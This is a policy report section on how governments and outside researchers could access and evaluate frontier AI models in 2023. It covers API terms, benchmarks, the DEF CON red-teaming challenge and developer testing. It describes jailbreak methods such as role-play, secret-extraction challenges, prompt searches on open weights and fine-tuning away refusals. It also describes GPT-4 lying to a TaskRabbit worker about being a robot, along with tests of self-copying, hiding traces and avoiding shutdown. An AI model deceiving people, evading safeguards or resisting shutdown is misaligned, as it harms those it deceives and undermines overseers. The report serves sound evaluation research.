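An official could subscribe to ChatGPT, join the waiting list for GPT-4's API or ask Anthropic for access to Claude. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) lists what the developers' APIs offered on 10 August 2023, shortly after the period this report covers. The table below compares those findings with what a researcher could do with a copy of LLaMA's weights.

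| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | LLaMA's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send prompts automatically | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| See the probabilities of possible next tokens | Top five | No | No | All |
| Fine-tune the model | Base GPT-3 models only | Not as standard | No | Yes |
| Inspect or alter its internal workings | No | No | No | Yes |

An API was enough for a lot of testing. Bucknall and Trager found that most evaluations at the time required only sending prompts and reading the replies, though it was preferable to fine-tune the model for the evaluation first. An agency could have used the API to run a benchmark or an uplift study on GPT-4, but not to fine-tune the model to remove its refusals.

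An agency could have done everything in the table with LLaMA, but LLaMA was a weaker model. A government lawyer might have objected to using the leaked copy instead of applying to Meta for access.

### What OpenAI's terms allowed

Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2023), dated 14 March, customers could test models by collecting replies automatically through the API, but not by running a script on the ChatGPT website, and they had to stay within the rate limits. They could not try to discover a model's "underlying components", which probably ruled out attempts to work out GPT-4's structure from its replies. By August, OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) also explicitly banned model extraction, which means using a model's replies to reconstruct it.

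An agency could have protected secret test questions better by using the API than by using ChatGPT. OpenAI promised not to use text sent through the API to develop or improve its services, so the questions should not have ended up in the next model's training data. ChatGPT users had to opt out to get the same protection. OpenAI could still use text from both to run the service and enforce its policies, so its employees might still have read the questions.

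An agency that tested for dangerous abilities could have lost its account. Repeated requests for help with breaking into networks look much like an attacker's, and OpenAI could suspend a customer whose use posed a security risk. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023), from February, also warned of suspension for repeated or serious violations. Customers who discovered a vulnerability had to report it to OpenAI promptly and in detail. If vulnerabilities included ways of getting round the model's refusals, an intelligence agency might not have wanted to report them.

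In its *Sharing & publication policy*, which seems to date from the GPT-3 period, OpenAI welcomed publications about weaknesses in its models. Researchers could apply for subsidised access, and the suggested topics included misuse and red-teaming. OpenAI warned that applications took time and that it would not support all of them. A government team planning a cyberattack test would have been wise to ask OpenAI for permission first, and might well have got it.

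A US federal agency would probably have needed to negotiate with OpenAI. The standard terms required customers to cover OpenAI's losses from claims over their use of the service, and federal agencies generally cannot make open-ended promises to pay. The terms did allow for separate agreements with large customers.

### GPT-4 in the government cloud

Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Offers OpenAI’s GPT-4 Model to US Government Customers* (2023) reports that on 7 June 2023 Microsoft opened GPT-4 and GPT-3 to customers of Azure Government, its cloud service for US public bodies. This gave US agencies a more suitable route to the models.

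The models stayed in Microsoft's commercial cloud. According to Microsoft's *Unlock new insights with Azure OpenAI Service for government*, an agency kept its data and software in Azure Government and sent only encrypted prompts to the model over Microsoft's own network. Microsoft said it would not use the data for training, and approved customers could ask it not to log or store their prompts and replies. This protected secret questions better than OpenAI's standard terms did, but the commercial cloud was still unsuitable for classified information about weapons.

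Customers could also apply to change the content filters, which screen the model's inputs and outputs. This would have helped a tester, but GPT-4 would still have refused some requests because OpenAI had trained it to.

Microsoft was selling the service for everyday government work. Bloomberg News' *Microsoft Is Bringing OpenAI's GPT-4 AI Model to US Government Agencies* (2023) lists answering research questions, writing code and summarising field reports as examples. An agency needed Microsoft's approval and then its own security authorisation for whatever it built, so one that started on 7 June would have struggled to finish a test by the end of June. Microsoft (2023) did not plan to offer a preview of the models inside Azure Government itself until early 2024.

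### Did any official test GPT-4 or Claude before release?

These contracts covered only models that were already on sale. An official would have needed an invitation from OpenAI to test GPT-4 before March 2023. The company invited outsiders, including ARC Evals, but there is no public record of OpenAI or Anthropic inviting a US or UK government team.

The best-documented contact between OpenAI and American politicians in those months was a sales pitch. A few weeks after ChatGPT came out, when anyone could already use it, Sam Altman demonstrated it to more than 20 lawmakers at a breakfast in the Capitol, according to The New York Times' *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (2023).

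The lack of a public record is fairly weak evidence that governments had no access, because a company could have shown a model to an official in confidence, and an intelligence agency would have had no reason to announce it. The timing is stronger evidence, because for about half of the six months OpenAI spent refining GPT-4, ChatGPT had not yet made chatbots a political subject, and officials had little reason to ask for a test.

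### The DEF CON exercise

On 4 May 2023 the White House announced an "independent commitment" by seven companies to let the public test their "existing" AI systems at the DEF CON hacker convention in August. The White House published no contract, so the companies could probably have pulled out without legal consequence. More companies eventually joined. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI, and mentions Microsoft as a participant.

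Over two and a half days, 2,244 people took turns at 156 laptops. Each person had 50 minutes to attempt as many of 21 challenges as possible. In the most popular challenge, participants tried to make the model reveal a credit card number it had been told to keep secret. In another, they tried to talk a model playing a company's systems administrator into granting administrator rights. Other challenges were to get a model to do a sum wrong or describe an ocean that doesn't exist. Participants who thought they had succeeded submitted the conversation for grading.

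The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, give the first results. Participants held 17,469 conversations and submitted 6,384, of which the organisers accepted 2,702 as successful. The slides give an acceptance rate of 45.39 per cent, but 2,702 out of 6,384 is 42.3 per cent. About 15 per cent of all conversations led to an accepted submission. This figure doesn't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use, because participants were trying to make them fail and some presumably ran out of time.

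The results could not show which company's model was safest. According to a later report by some of the organisers, whose summary appears in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the data did not identify the company behind each reply. The models were also not comparable, because some companies supplied research models with little safety training while others supplied products with extra layers of protection.

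The report was more useful on how people get round a model's safeguards. Asking the model to play a role or write a story worked well. Speaking with authority on a subject also worked well and could lead the model to agree with a false claim. These methods are hard to tell from normal use of a chatbot, so a company cannot simply block them.

None of the challenges measured how much a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon. The closest was probably one that asked for detailed instructions on secretly watching another person. CyberScoop concluded that the event had exposed wide gaps in the models' safety systems, which seems fair given the 2,702 successes. But the exercise had no control group, so it could not show how much these gaps mattered.

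The government mainly helped with the design. Alan Mislove, who worked in the White House science office, wrote in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023) that the office gave the organisers technical help. The challenges followed the office's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles for protecting the public. The National Science Foundation supported the event, and NIST planned to work on a paper about the results. Mislove wrote that the organisers would give the data to the companies to help them improve their models, and that the organisers hoped to share it with approved researchers later. Federal staff got some experience of designing a large red-teaming exercise, but the arrangement did not give them access to the models for their own tests.

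### The British pledge

Sunak announced the UK's agreement in one sentence of his speech on 12 June, saying that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised "early or priority access" to their models for safety work and other research. He expected this to improve evaluations, but did not say which models he meant, or whether officials would get an API account or a copy of the weights.

"Early" access suggests access to a model before its public release, but "priority" access could mean only skipping the queue for a released one, such as the waiting list for GPT-4 in March. A week after the speech, The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) reported that it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share.

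The UK government published no signed agreement, so it probably could not have enforced the pledge. By April 2024 only Google DeepMind had given the UK a model before release, according to Politico reporting summarised by the AI Safety Newsletter. OpenAI and Anthropic had not kept the pledge if it meant early access, but they may have if it meant priority access.

The pledge also came too late to make much difference in early 2023, because the taskforce did not yet have a research team to use whatever the companies provided.

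### What "deep" access meant

In September 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce reported that the companies had "already committed to giving us deep model access", and credited this to Sunak's announcement. It did not define "deep". The phrase could have meant access to the weights, a version of the model without refusals, the ability to fine-tune a model on the developer's servers, or permission to study its internal calculations there. An evaluator could do a great deal with any of the last three without holding a copy of the model.

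The taskforce planned to fine-tune models and study their internal workings. Its researchers could have done this work on LLaMA or another open model, so the plans don't show that the taskforce had the weights of a frontier model.

Three weeks later, officials were still negotiating to examine the internal workings of the companies' models, according to Bloomberg Law's *UK Seeks Greater Access to AI Companies’ Technology* (2023), which summarises a Financial Times story. The developers had no obligation to agree, and were reluctant because they might expose trade secrets or become targets for hackers. Information Age's *UK government calls for AI infrastructure access ahead of global summit* added that a deal would make this the first government to see how AI companies' models worked internally.

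The Financial Times relied on unnamed sources, but its account is more specific than the taskforce's phrase and fits the wording of the June pledge. If the UK had already had the weights, its officials would have had little need to negotiate to look inside the models. In September, the taskforce most likely had a promise of generous access and was still working out the details.

### The US commitments of July 2023

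On 21 July seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House that they would have new models tested before release, partly by independent experts. The promise covered only models more powerful than those already on the market, so it excluded GPT-4. It also did not guarantee a role for government testers.

The commitments were voluntary. The FTC might have been able to treat a broken public promise as deceptive, but only after the company had released the model. Three years later, OpenAI let US officials review its Astra model before release, and Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) describes that review as voluntary too.

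## What evaluation methods were available outside the developers?

In early 2023, a capable outsider could download free software to measure a language model's general knowledge, reasoning and social biases. Researchers at Stanford University had already tested 30 models this way. No established public test measured whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and nobody had a reliable way to show that a model lacked such an ability.

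### How a multiple-choice benchmark works

MMLU, the benchmark OpenAI used on GPT-4, is one of the easiest to run. Students collected its questions by hand from free online sources, such as practice questions for medical licensing exams (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*). Each question has four possible answers. The tester gives the model up to five solved examples from the same subject, then the new question and the word "Answer:". A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, so the tester compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" and takes the most likely letter as the model's answer. The score is the percentage of correct answers.

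Random guessing would score 25 per cent on the MMLU benchmark. Crowdworkers with no special training scored 34.5 per cent, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated, partly by guesswork, that experts in each subject would score about 89.8 per cent. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9 per cent overall, with 69 per cent on US foreign policy and 26 per cent on college chemistry.

Forecasters had predicted a top score of 63.4 per cent on the MMLU benchmark by June 2023, but DeepMind's Chinchilla reached 67.6 per cent in March 2022, according to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). A government that built its testing around MMLU would soon have needed a harder benchmark.

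### Stanford's HELM

In November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, Stanford researchers published HELM, a much broader set of tests. Developers had been choosing their own benchmarks, which made their models hard to compare. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) found that the average model had published results on only 17.9 per cent of HELM's core tests. Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model had no test in common. The Stanford team ran the same tests on almost every model, which raised the average to 96 per cent.

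| | HELM in November 2022 |
|---|---|
| Models | 30, from 12 organisations |
| Access to the models | 10 open, 17 limited, 3 closed to the public |
| Scenarios | 42 (16 core, 26 more specialised) |
| Measures | Accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity, efficiency |
| Runs (one model on one scenario) | 4,939 |
| Queries | About 17.4 million |
| Cost | $38,001 for commercial APIs, plus about 19,500 GPU hours |

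A scenario is a kind of task, such as summarising news articles or answering questions about a story. For the core scenarios, the team measured more than accuracy wherever it could, including calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right) and robustness (whether it still answers correctly when the question contains typing errors or similar changes). On one set of questions about stories, the score of a model from Microsoft and Nvidia fell from 72.6 per cent to 38.9 per cent when the team made such changes.

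Either government could have afforded this, since the computing and API fees together would have come to less than $100,000, even at $3 an hour for each chip. Labour was a bigger obstacle, because the paper has 50 authors, more than twice the number of AI positions at NIST. A government could have saved much of that work by reusing the code, which Stanford released along with every prompt and reply.

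Stanford also tested models that the public could not use. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) explains that the company gave HELM's developers API access. Stanford had no legal power to demand access, so a government agency could probably have got similar access for a similar test by asking.

HELM's specialised scenarios covered language, knowledge, reasoning, copyright, disinformation, bias and toxic text. None covered hacking or weapons, and disinformation was the closest to a national security threat. The largest models wrote realistic headlines supporting a given claim, but had mixed results when asked to write text urging people to act.

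### BIG-bench, the EleutherAI harness and OpenAI Evals

BIG-bench was a collection of 204 tests, written by more than 450 authors, on subjects ranging from science to social reasoning. Anthropic gave up on using it after its engineers struggled to install the software, could not run all the tests in a reasonable time and found bugs in some of them. A small government team would probably have had even more difficulty using it.

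The research group EleutherAI offered a simpler tool, the Language Model Evaluation Harness, which runs many existing benchmarks through one program. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) later described what the harness's makers had learned. In March 2023, alongside GPT-4, OpenAI released Evals, an open-source program that let users write their own questions and scoring rules. An agency could have used Evals to automate a test made of secret questions, though it would still have had to write the questions.

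### One model, three scores

Small changes to a test's formatting can alter a model's score. Anthropic found that replacing "(A)" with "(1)", or adding a space before an answer, could move a model's MMLU score by about 5 percentage points, or about 700 of the test's 14,079 questions.

Larger changes to how questions are presented can make a good model look incapable. Liang and colleagues tested Meta's OPT model on HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark. The model scored 79.1 per cent when they presented each possible answer in a separate prompt. When they listed the answers together, as in a multiple-choice exam, and gave it five solved examples first, it scored 30.2 per cent, only slightly better than guessing.

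The scoring method matters as well. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, published a leaderboard based on the EleutherAI harness, and users noticed that LLaMA's MMLU scores were much lower than those Meta had published. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares three programs that ran the same questions:

| Model | Original MMLU program | HELM | Harness, January 2023 version |
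|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 65 billion parameters | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA, 30 billion | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon, 40 billion | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX, 20 billion | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

The original program compared the probabilities of the four letters. HELM required the model to write the correct letter, and any other word counted as wrong. The harness compared the probabilities of the full answers, including their text. The prompts also differed slightly in wording. Falcon beat the largest LLaMA model with the harness but lost by at least 6 points with the other two programs.

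An official who tested LLaMA with the January harness might have concluded that Meta had exaggerated its score by 15 points. EleutherAI's contributors later changed the harness to match the original method. That method also did not work on Claude or PaLM 2 through their standard APIs, because those APIs did not return token probabilities.

Developers' benchmark scores were still hard to reproduce after early 2023. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) gives the example of a Gemini model that scored 71.8 per cent in Google's paper and 65.22 per cent in a test by outside researchers. Developers often published too little about their prompts for anyone to repeat their tests.

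Public benchmarks are also easy to cheat on, because the answers are online. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025), researchers deliberately trained models on the test questions from a later version of HELM. Shevlane and colleagues compare training a model to pass an audit with Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, and suggest keeping some tests private, as NIST did with its photographs of faces.

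### What has replaced these tools

Most of these tools are now obsolete or no longer actively developed. In December 2023, *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues) introduced a smaller version of HELM with ten scenarios and called the original "quite heavyweight". HELM went into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark*, and Stanford plans no new official evaluations.

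Hugging Face replaced MMLU and HellaSwag on its leaderboard in 2024. Its *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that models had reached human-level scores on them and that some newer models showed signs of having trained on the questions. The replacements included GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and a harder version of MMLU. Hugging Face has since archived the leaderboard, after testing more than 11,000 models.

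OpenAI's open-source Evals program is separate from its hosted service of the same name, which OpenAI scheduled to close on 30 November 2026. A VIPS guide lists alternatives to the open-source program, including the EleutherAI harness and Inspect AI, a framework that the British AI Safety Institute developed.

Many newer tests give a model tools and a computer to work on, which makes the tests more like real tasks but harder to run. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in one programming benchmark because of trouble with the computing environments.

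### What each level of access allows

A tester's choice of methods depends on access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) calls a system a "black box" if the tester can see only its inputs and outputs, and a "white box" if the tester can also examine and change its workings.

| Access | What a tester can do | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
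| API | Send prompts and read replies | Untried prompts may bring out other abilities |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further and test it again | Training may teach a skill as well as reveal one |
| Weights | Run, fine-tune, inspect and alter the model | Researchers understand little of what they see inside |
| Developer's records | Check the training data, methods and internal test results | Records are no substitute for testing the model |

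A tester with API access may end up measuring the safeguards instead of the model. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 recently refused some benchmark questions. When the testing company Vals AI let an older Claude model answer these, the combined score on difficult science questions was 93.18 per cent. The score fell sharply when Vals AI counted refusals as wrong answers, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, although the model's scientific knowledge was the same.

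Fine-tuning gives a better estimate of hidden ability. A tester could train a model on a few hundred security questions with full answers, then give it new questions. If the model had been refusing to answer, this training might remove the refusals. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training.

Fine-tuning can also improve performance on harmless tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues found that UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model that its developers had fine-tuned on other question-and-answer datasets, scored 48.9 per cent on MMLU. GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters but no such training, scored 5 points less. A tester who used only prompts might therefore underestimate what a model could do after cheap extra training.

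Someone with the weights can also calculate how a small change to the prompt would affect the chance of a forbidden reply. A program can use those calculations to search for prompts that defeat the safeguards, which is much faster than trial and error. Some of these prompts work on other models too. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from searches on open models, so a government could have used LLaMA to prepare a tougher test of a closed model.

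The weights also let researchers look for information inside a model. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a chatbot tells conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. Comparing its replies can reveal this behavior but can't rule it out. The tester could also train a simple program to predict the user's politics from the chatbot's internal calculations. If the program does no better than chance, those calculations may not contain information about the user's politics. This result is only suggestive, because the program may have missed information that was there, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

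### Is testing from the outside enough?

"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" (Casper et al., 2024) argues that testers need more than the ability to query a model and see its outputs. There are too many possible prompts to try them all, so testers have to guess which ones matter and can easily miss a failure that only an unusual prompt would trigger. Several coauthors worked at Apollo Research, which tests models and would benefit from better access.

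Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should at least be able to test a model from the outside. A harmful reply is clear evidence about the system that produced it, whereas a suspicious pattern in the training data may not affect the system's behavior. Testers can also use the same prompts on models with very different designs, without the developer having to reveal its secrets. They accept that prompts alone are sometimes insufficient, but think auditors often don't need access to everything the developer used.

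The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. An auditor can check whether hiring software favours men by submitting matching applications from men and women and comparing the results. It is harder for a government to rule out that a model will help with biological weapons, because one overlooked prompt could matter. Casper and colleagues have the stronger case on tests meant to rule out such help.

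Developers could have allowed deeper tests without sharing the model's weights. For example, an evaluator could write a test using a mock version of the model and have the developer run it on the real one, or work on the developer's premises under supervision. The research centre GovAI had recommended controlled access of this general kind in its evidence to the UK's computing review, so the idea had reached the British government before GPT-4 came out.

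Outside evaluators still often get limited access and little time. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. The European Union's code of practice suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations.

### The missing tests for dangerous abilities

Shevlane and colleagues wrote in May 2023 that very few evaluations deliberately addressed extreme risks, and that the network of outside auditors was under-developed. Some developers and ARC Evals had begun work on such evaluations, but there was no standard test that a government could download. Anthropic had told Congress in April that techniques for measuring harmful behaviour were lacking.

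This gap was partly deliberate. Test writers have good reason not to publish questions and correct answers about weapons, because these could help someone train a more dangerous model. A government would have had to write its own tests or persuade a developer to share its tests.

In October 2023 Anthropic described red-teaming for national security as "more art than science". Experts each tested in their own way, so it was hard to compare models or repeat a result. Testing also carried a legal risk, because a model might produce information that the law restricts. Anthropic wanted the government to protect companies that tested for national security risks in good faith.

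Even a test of something less dangerous takes a lot of work. BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, took about two person-years of work, spread across eight people over six months. One of Anthropic's best engineers then needed a week to get it running. Some of the company's models got a perfect score for lack of bias because they weren't answering the questions. This came to light when a colleague asked whether they were.

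### Deciding what counts as dangerous

Governments also had no agreed threshold for how much help from a model was too much. Suppose 10 of 50 novices complete a hacking exercise with a chatbot, and 6 of 50 complete it without one. With so few people, the difference of 8 percentage points could easily be due to chance. By the usual statistical standard, the results are consistent with anything from a 6-point decrease to a 22-point increase.

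Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a statistical test in which the law assigns the burden of proof. If the law presumes that a model is safe, the government has not proved its case against this one. If the developer has to show that the model adds less than 10 points, the developer has not done so either. A larger study would narrow the range, but somebody would still have to choose the limit and decide whether blocking a safe model is worse than releasing a dangerous one.

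### Why a model's inability is hard to prove

A single success shows that a model can do something, but a failure may only mean that the tester used the wrong prompt, as with GPT-3 before researchers discovered step-by-step prompting. Apollo Research's *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (2024) points out that new prompting methods kept raising models' scores on MMLU years after the benchmark came out.

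Asking more questions helps only up to a point. If a tester picks 1,000 prompts at random from normal use, and the model never gives dangerous help, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 0.3 per cent. That still allows up to 3,000 dangerous replies in a million conversations. The calculation also does not apply to attackers, who do not choose their prompts at random.

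METR (2024), formerly ARC Evals, recommended measuring what a model could do after a plausible amount of improvement, for example with better prompts, extra tools or fine-tuning. This makes a negative result more convincing, but METR acknowledged that it is hard to put an upper limit on what clever prompting and tools might add.

### The House committee's letter

On 14 December 2023, six leaders of the House Science Committee and its subcommittees, three from each party, wrote to NIST's director about the new US AI Safety Institute. They warned that developing new sets of tests to measure the trustworthiness of successive language models "could itself take years" (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research*, 2023). They also complained that AI safety researchers often cited one another, did not revise their work enough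 in response to outside experts, and disagreed about basic definitions.

The letter was mainly about how NIST should award research money, and politicians rather than evaluators wrote it. But their estimate is believable, given that one benchmark of social bias took two person-years of work. The estimate also suggests that money alone would not have given either government a sound set of tests by June 2023.

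A government could have run a narrower study in that time, such as a test of how much GPT-4 helped people complete a single hacking exercise. The result would have applied only to that exercise and that version of the model, but officials could have obtained it without waiting for a complete science of evaluation.

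## What could the developers themselves test?

In early 2023 the developers could test a frontier model for months before release, in versions the public never saw, and retrain it if they disliked the results. OpenAI published the fullest account of such testing. But when OpenAI and Anthropic tested for the most dangerous abilities, such as helping with weapons, they relied mainly on a fairly small number of outside experts asking questions, and they published few measurements.

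### OpenAI's seven months with GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. It began recruiting outside experts to test the model that month, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which includes a "system card" about the model's risks. This was about three months before the public first saw ChatGPT. OpenAI staff ran adversarial tests on the launch version of GPT-4 on 10 March 2023, four days before its release.

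The more than 50 outside experts came from fields such as chemistry, nuclear risk, law and healthcare. OpenAI acknowledged that they typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that its way of finding them probably favoured the risks that worry academics and AI companies. It thanked 41 testers by name, leaving at least ten unnamed. The unnamed testers could have included a government official, though nothing published suggests it.

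OpenAI mostly reported findings on two versions of GPT-4. It had trained GPT-4-early to follow instructions but had added few safeguards. GPT-4-launch was the finished product. An evaluator looking for dangerous abilities would want the early version. OpenAI did not concentrate on the base model, which had no fine-tuning, because the experts found it hard to use. A government that obtained GPT-4's raw weights might have had the same trouble until its engineers fine-tuned the model.

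The system card covers 12 areas of risk: false statements, harmful content, bias, disinformation, weapons, privacy, cybersecurity, "risky emergent behaviors" such as seeking power, interactions with other systems, economic effects, faster competition between developers, and users trusting the model too much.

OpenAI automated much of its testing for ordinary harmful content. It wrote prompts meant to draw out hate speech, advice on self-harm or help with crimes. Classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) and human reviewers then judged the replies. Staff could repeat the tests quickly and compare each version of the model with the last.

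OpenAI used similar sorting to train the model. It had a copy of GPT-4 follow a written rubric to label each reply as, for example, a proper refusal, an evasive refusal or a harmful answer. During fine-tuning, OpenAI rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. Most of the training prompts came from users of OpenAI's products who had consented to this use.

By OpenAI's measurements, GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82 per cent less often than GPT-3.5. It handled sensitive requests, such as those for medical advice, in line with company policy 29 per cent more often. On a public set of prompts, 0.73 per cent of its replies were toxic, compared with 6.48 per cent for GPT-3.5.

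These are large improvements in how the model usually behaves, but they don't show what it can do. OpenAI wrote that the base model's harmful abilities remained latent after fine-tuning. Users could still reach some of them with "jailbreaks", prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards.

### What the experts found about weapons and hacking

The testers used both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines to research a set of questions about nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. The research was faster with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours with no loss of accuracy. This was the closest OpenAI came to an uplift study, but the company did not publish the number of questions, the number of testers or the average time saved.

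OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's information would be most useful to people without scientific training. The test only weakly supports that, because OpenAI had picked its testers for their expertise. An expert can spot a wrong answer and ask again, while a novice may believe it. The testers found many wrong answers, especially in longer replies, and instructions that were often too vague to use.

OpenAI hired outside security specialists for some of the hacking tests. They found that GPT-4 could explain some weaknesses in a program if the code was short enough for the model to process at once, but was poor at writing code to exploit them. It wrote realistic phishing emails when the tester supplied background about the target. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre took a similar view of ChatGPT but reported no tests.

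One tester connected GPT-4 to software tools, including one for searching scientific papers and another for checking whether a supplier sold a chemical. The tester asked for a compound similar to a leukaemia drug. GPT-4 used the tools to find alternatives that were for sale, and the tester bought one. The drug was harmless, but OpenAI noted that someone could use the same method to look for substitutes for dangerous compounds. An evaluator who tested the chatbot without these tools would have missed this risk.

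OpenAI could fix the problems that the experts found, while a government with API access could only report them. For example, GPT-4-early had helped with a request about making a dangerous chemical. OpenAI collected more training data on such requests, and the launch version refused.

### Could GPT-4 run on its own?

OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit that then housed ARC Evals, early access to GPT-4. ARC tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. OpenAI considered this risk speculative for the models of the time but possible with more advanced ones.

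A language model only produces text, so to let GPT-4 act, ARC wrote a simple program that ran any code the model wrote, showed it the result and repeated the process. GPT-4 could also reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC wanted to know whether this program, on a rented server with a little money and an account with a language model API, could earn more money, set up more copies of itself and make itself more robust.

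ARC broke the problem into smaller tasks. It had GPT-4 try to carry out a phishing attack on a particular person, install an open-source language model on a new server, make sensible plans, hide its traces on the server it was using, and hire people online for simple jobs.

The best-known example comes from the last of these tasks. GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. ARC had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

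This shows that GPT-4 could write a plausible lie to get past an obstacle, but not how often such a lie would work. OpenAI warned that it had chosen the examples in its system card to illustrate particular concerns. ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown in the real world.

ARC's access was better than any government is known to have had, but it was still limited. ARC could not fine-tune the model, which might have improved the model's performance on these tasks. It also did not have the final version, which could take in more text and was better at solving some problems. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement of these abilities in the launch model would require ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning, but it released GPT-4 before ARC had done either.

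ARC Evals later ran a more formal study with agents based on Claude and GPT-4. Its announcement, *ARC Evals new report*, described the work as a pilot for the tests that larger models would need. Outsiders have since gained deeper access in some cases. By 2026, a staff member at METR, as ARC Evals is now known, had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems to find weaknesses.

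### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Anthropic's largest published test used ordinary people instead of experts. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 attempts by 324 American crowdworkers to get a chatbot to "behave badly". Anthropic recruited 307 of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid them between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations. At that rate, all the conversations would have cost between $58,000 and $74,000, which either government could easily have afforded.

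At each turn, the worker saw two replies and chose the more harmful one. Anthropic used these choices to train a second model that scored replies for harmlessness. After the conversation, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Workers considered about 35 per cent of their attacks successful.

Anthropic compared models of three sizes, the largest with 52 billion parameters, and several ways of making them safer. Only the models fine-tuned with human feedback became harder to attack as they got larger. The most resistant system generated 16 replies at a time and kept the least harmful ones, but it often avoided harm by being evasive.

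Ganguli and colleagues reported weaknesses in their study. About 50 workers made roughly 80 per cent of the attacks, and some of them used templates, such as asking for an insult beginning with each letter in turn. People also disagreed about which attacks had worked. When three reviewers rated a sample of 1,000 conversations, their agreement with one another and with the original worker was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers counted each attack simply as a success or a failure.

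Anthropic also did not know whether a worker who asked for bomb-making instructions could tell if the answer would work. Although the models were trained partly on computer code, nobody in the study asked for malicious software. Anthropic's own staff successfully attacked the model by asking it to play a malevolent character, a type of attack missing from the crowdworkers' data. More attempts would not necessarily have filled these gaps. Anthropic suggested using specialist organisations, which is roughly what OpenAI did with GPT-4.

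### Tests written by language models

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, which Anthropic published in December 2022, describes a way to produce tests with less human labour. The company's researchers used language models to write 154 sets of test questions, and crowdworkers agreed with 90 to 100 per cent of the questions' labels. By comparison, the handwritten BBQ benchmark had taken two person-years.

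Some of the questions measured sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's opinion back to them, which was more common in larger models. More training with human feedback also made some results worse, with models expressing stronger views on gun rights and immigration and a greater desire to avoid being shut down.

A model's answers about shutdown are only weak evidence of what it would do if it could prevent a shutdown. The questions measured tendencies in a model's answers, so they could not show whether it could help with a cyberattack. But Anthropic released all 154 sets of questions, and a government team could have run them on any model it could reach through an API.

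### Anthropic's biosecurity tests

Anthropic's work on biological weapons was much closer to what a national security official would have wanted. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*, published on 26 July 2023, reported that the company had spent more than 150 hours over the previous six months testing its model with leading biosecurity experts. The project was small, since 150 hours is just under four weeks' work for one person.

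The experts began by working out what information would be dangerous, how someone would combine it to cause harm, and how accurate it would need to be. A single alarming reply was usually not enough, because an attacker would need many correct pieces of information. They then questioned the model through a secure interface without the monitoring and enforcement tools on Anthropic's public products, and learned how to jailbreak it. Anthropic turned some of their findings into repeatable tests with numerical results, but did not publish them.

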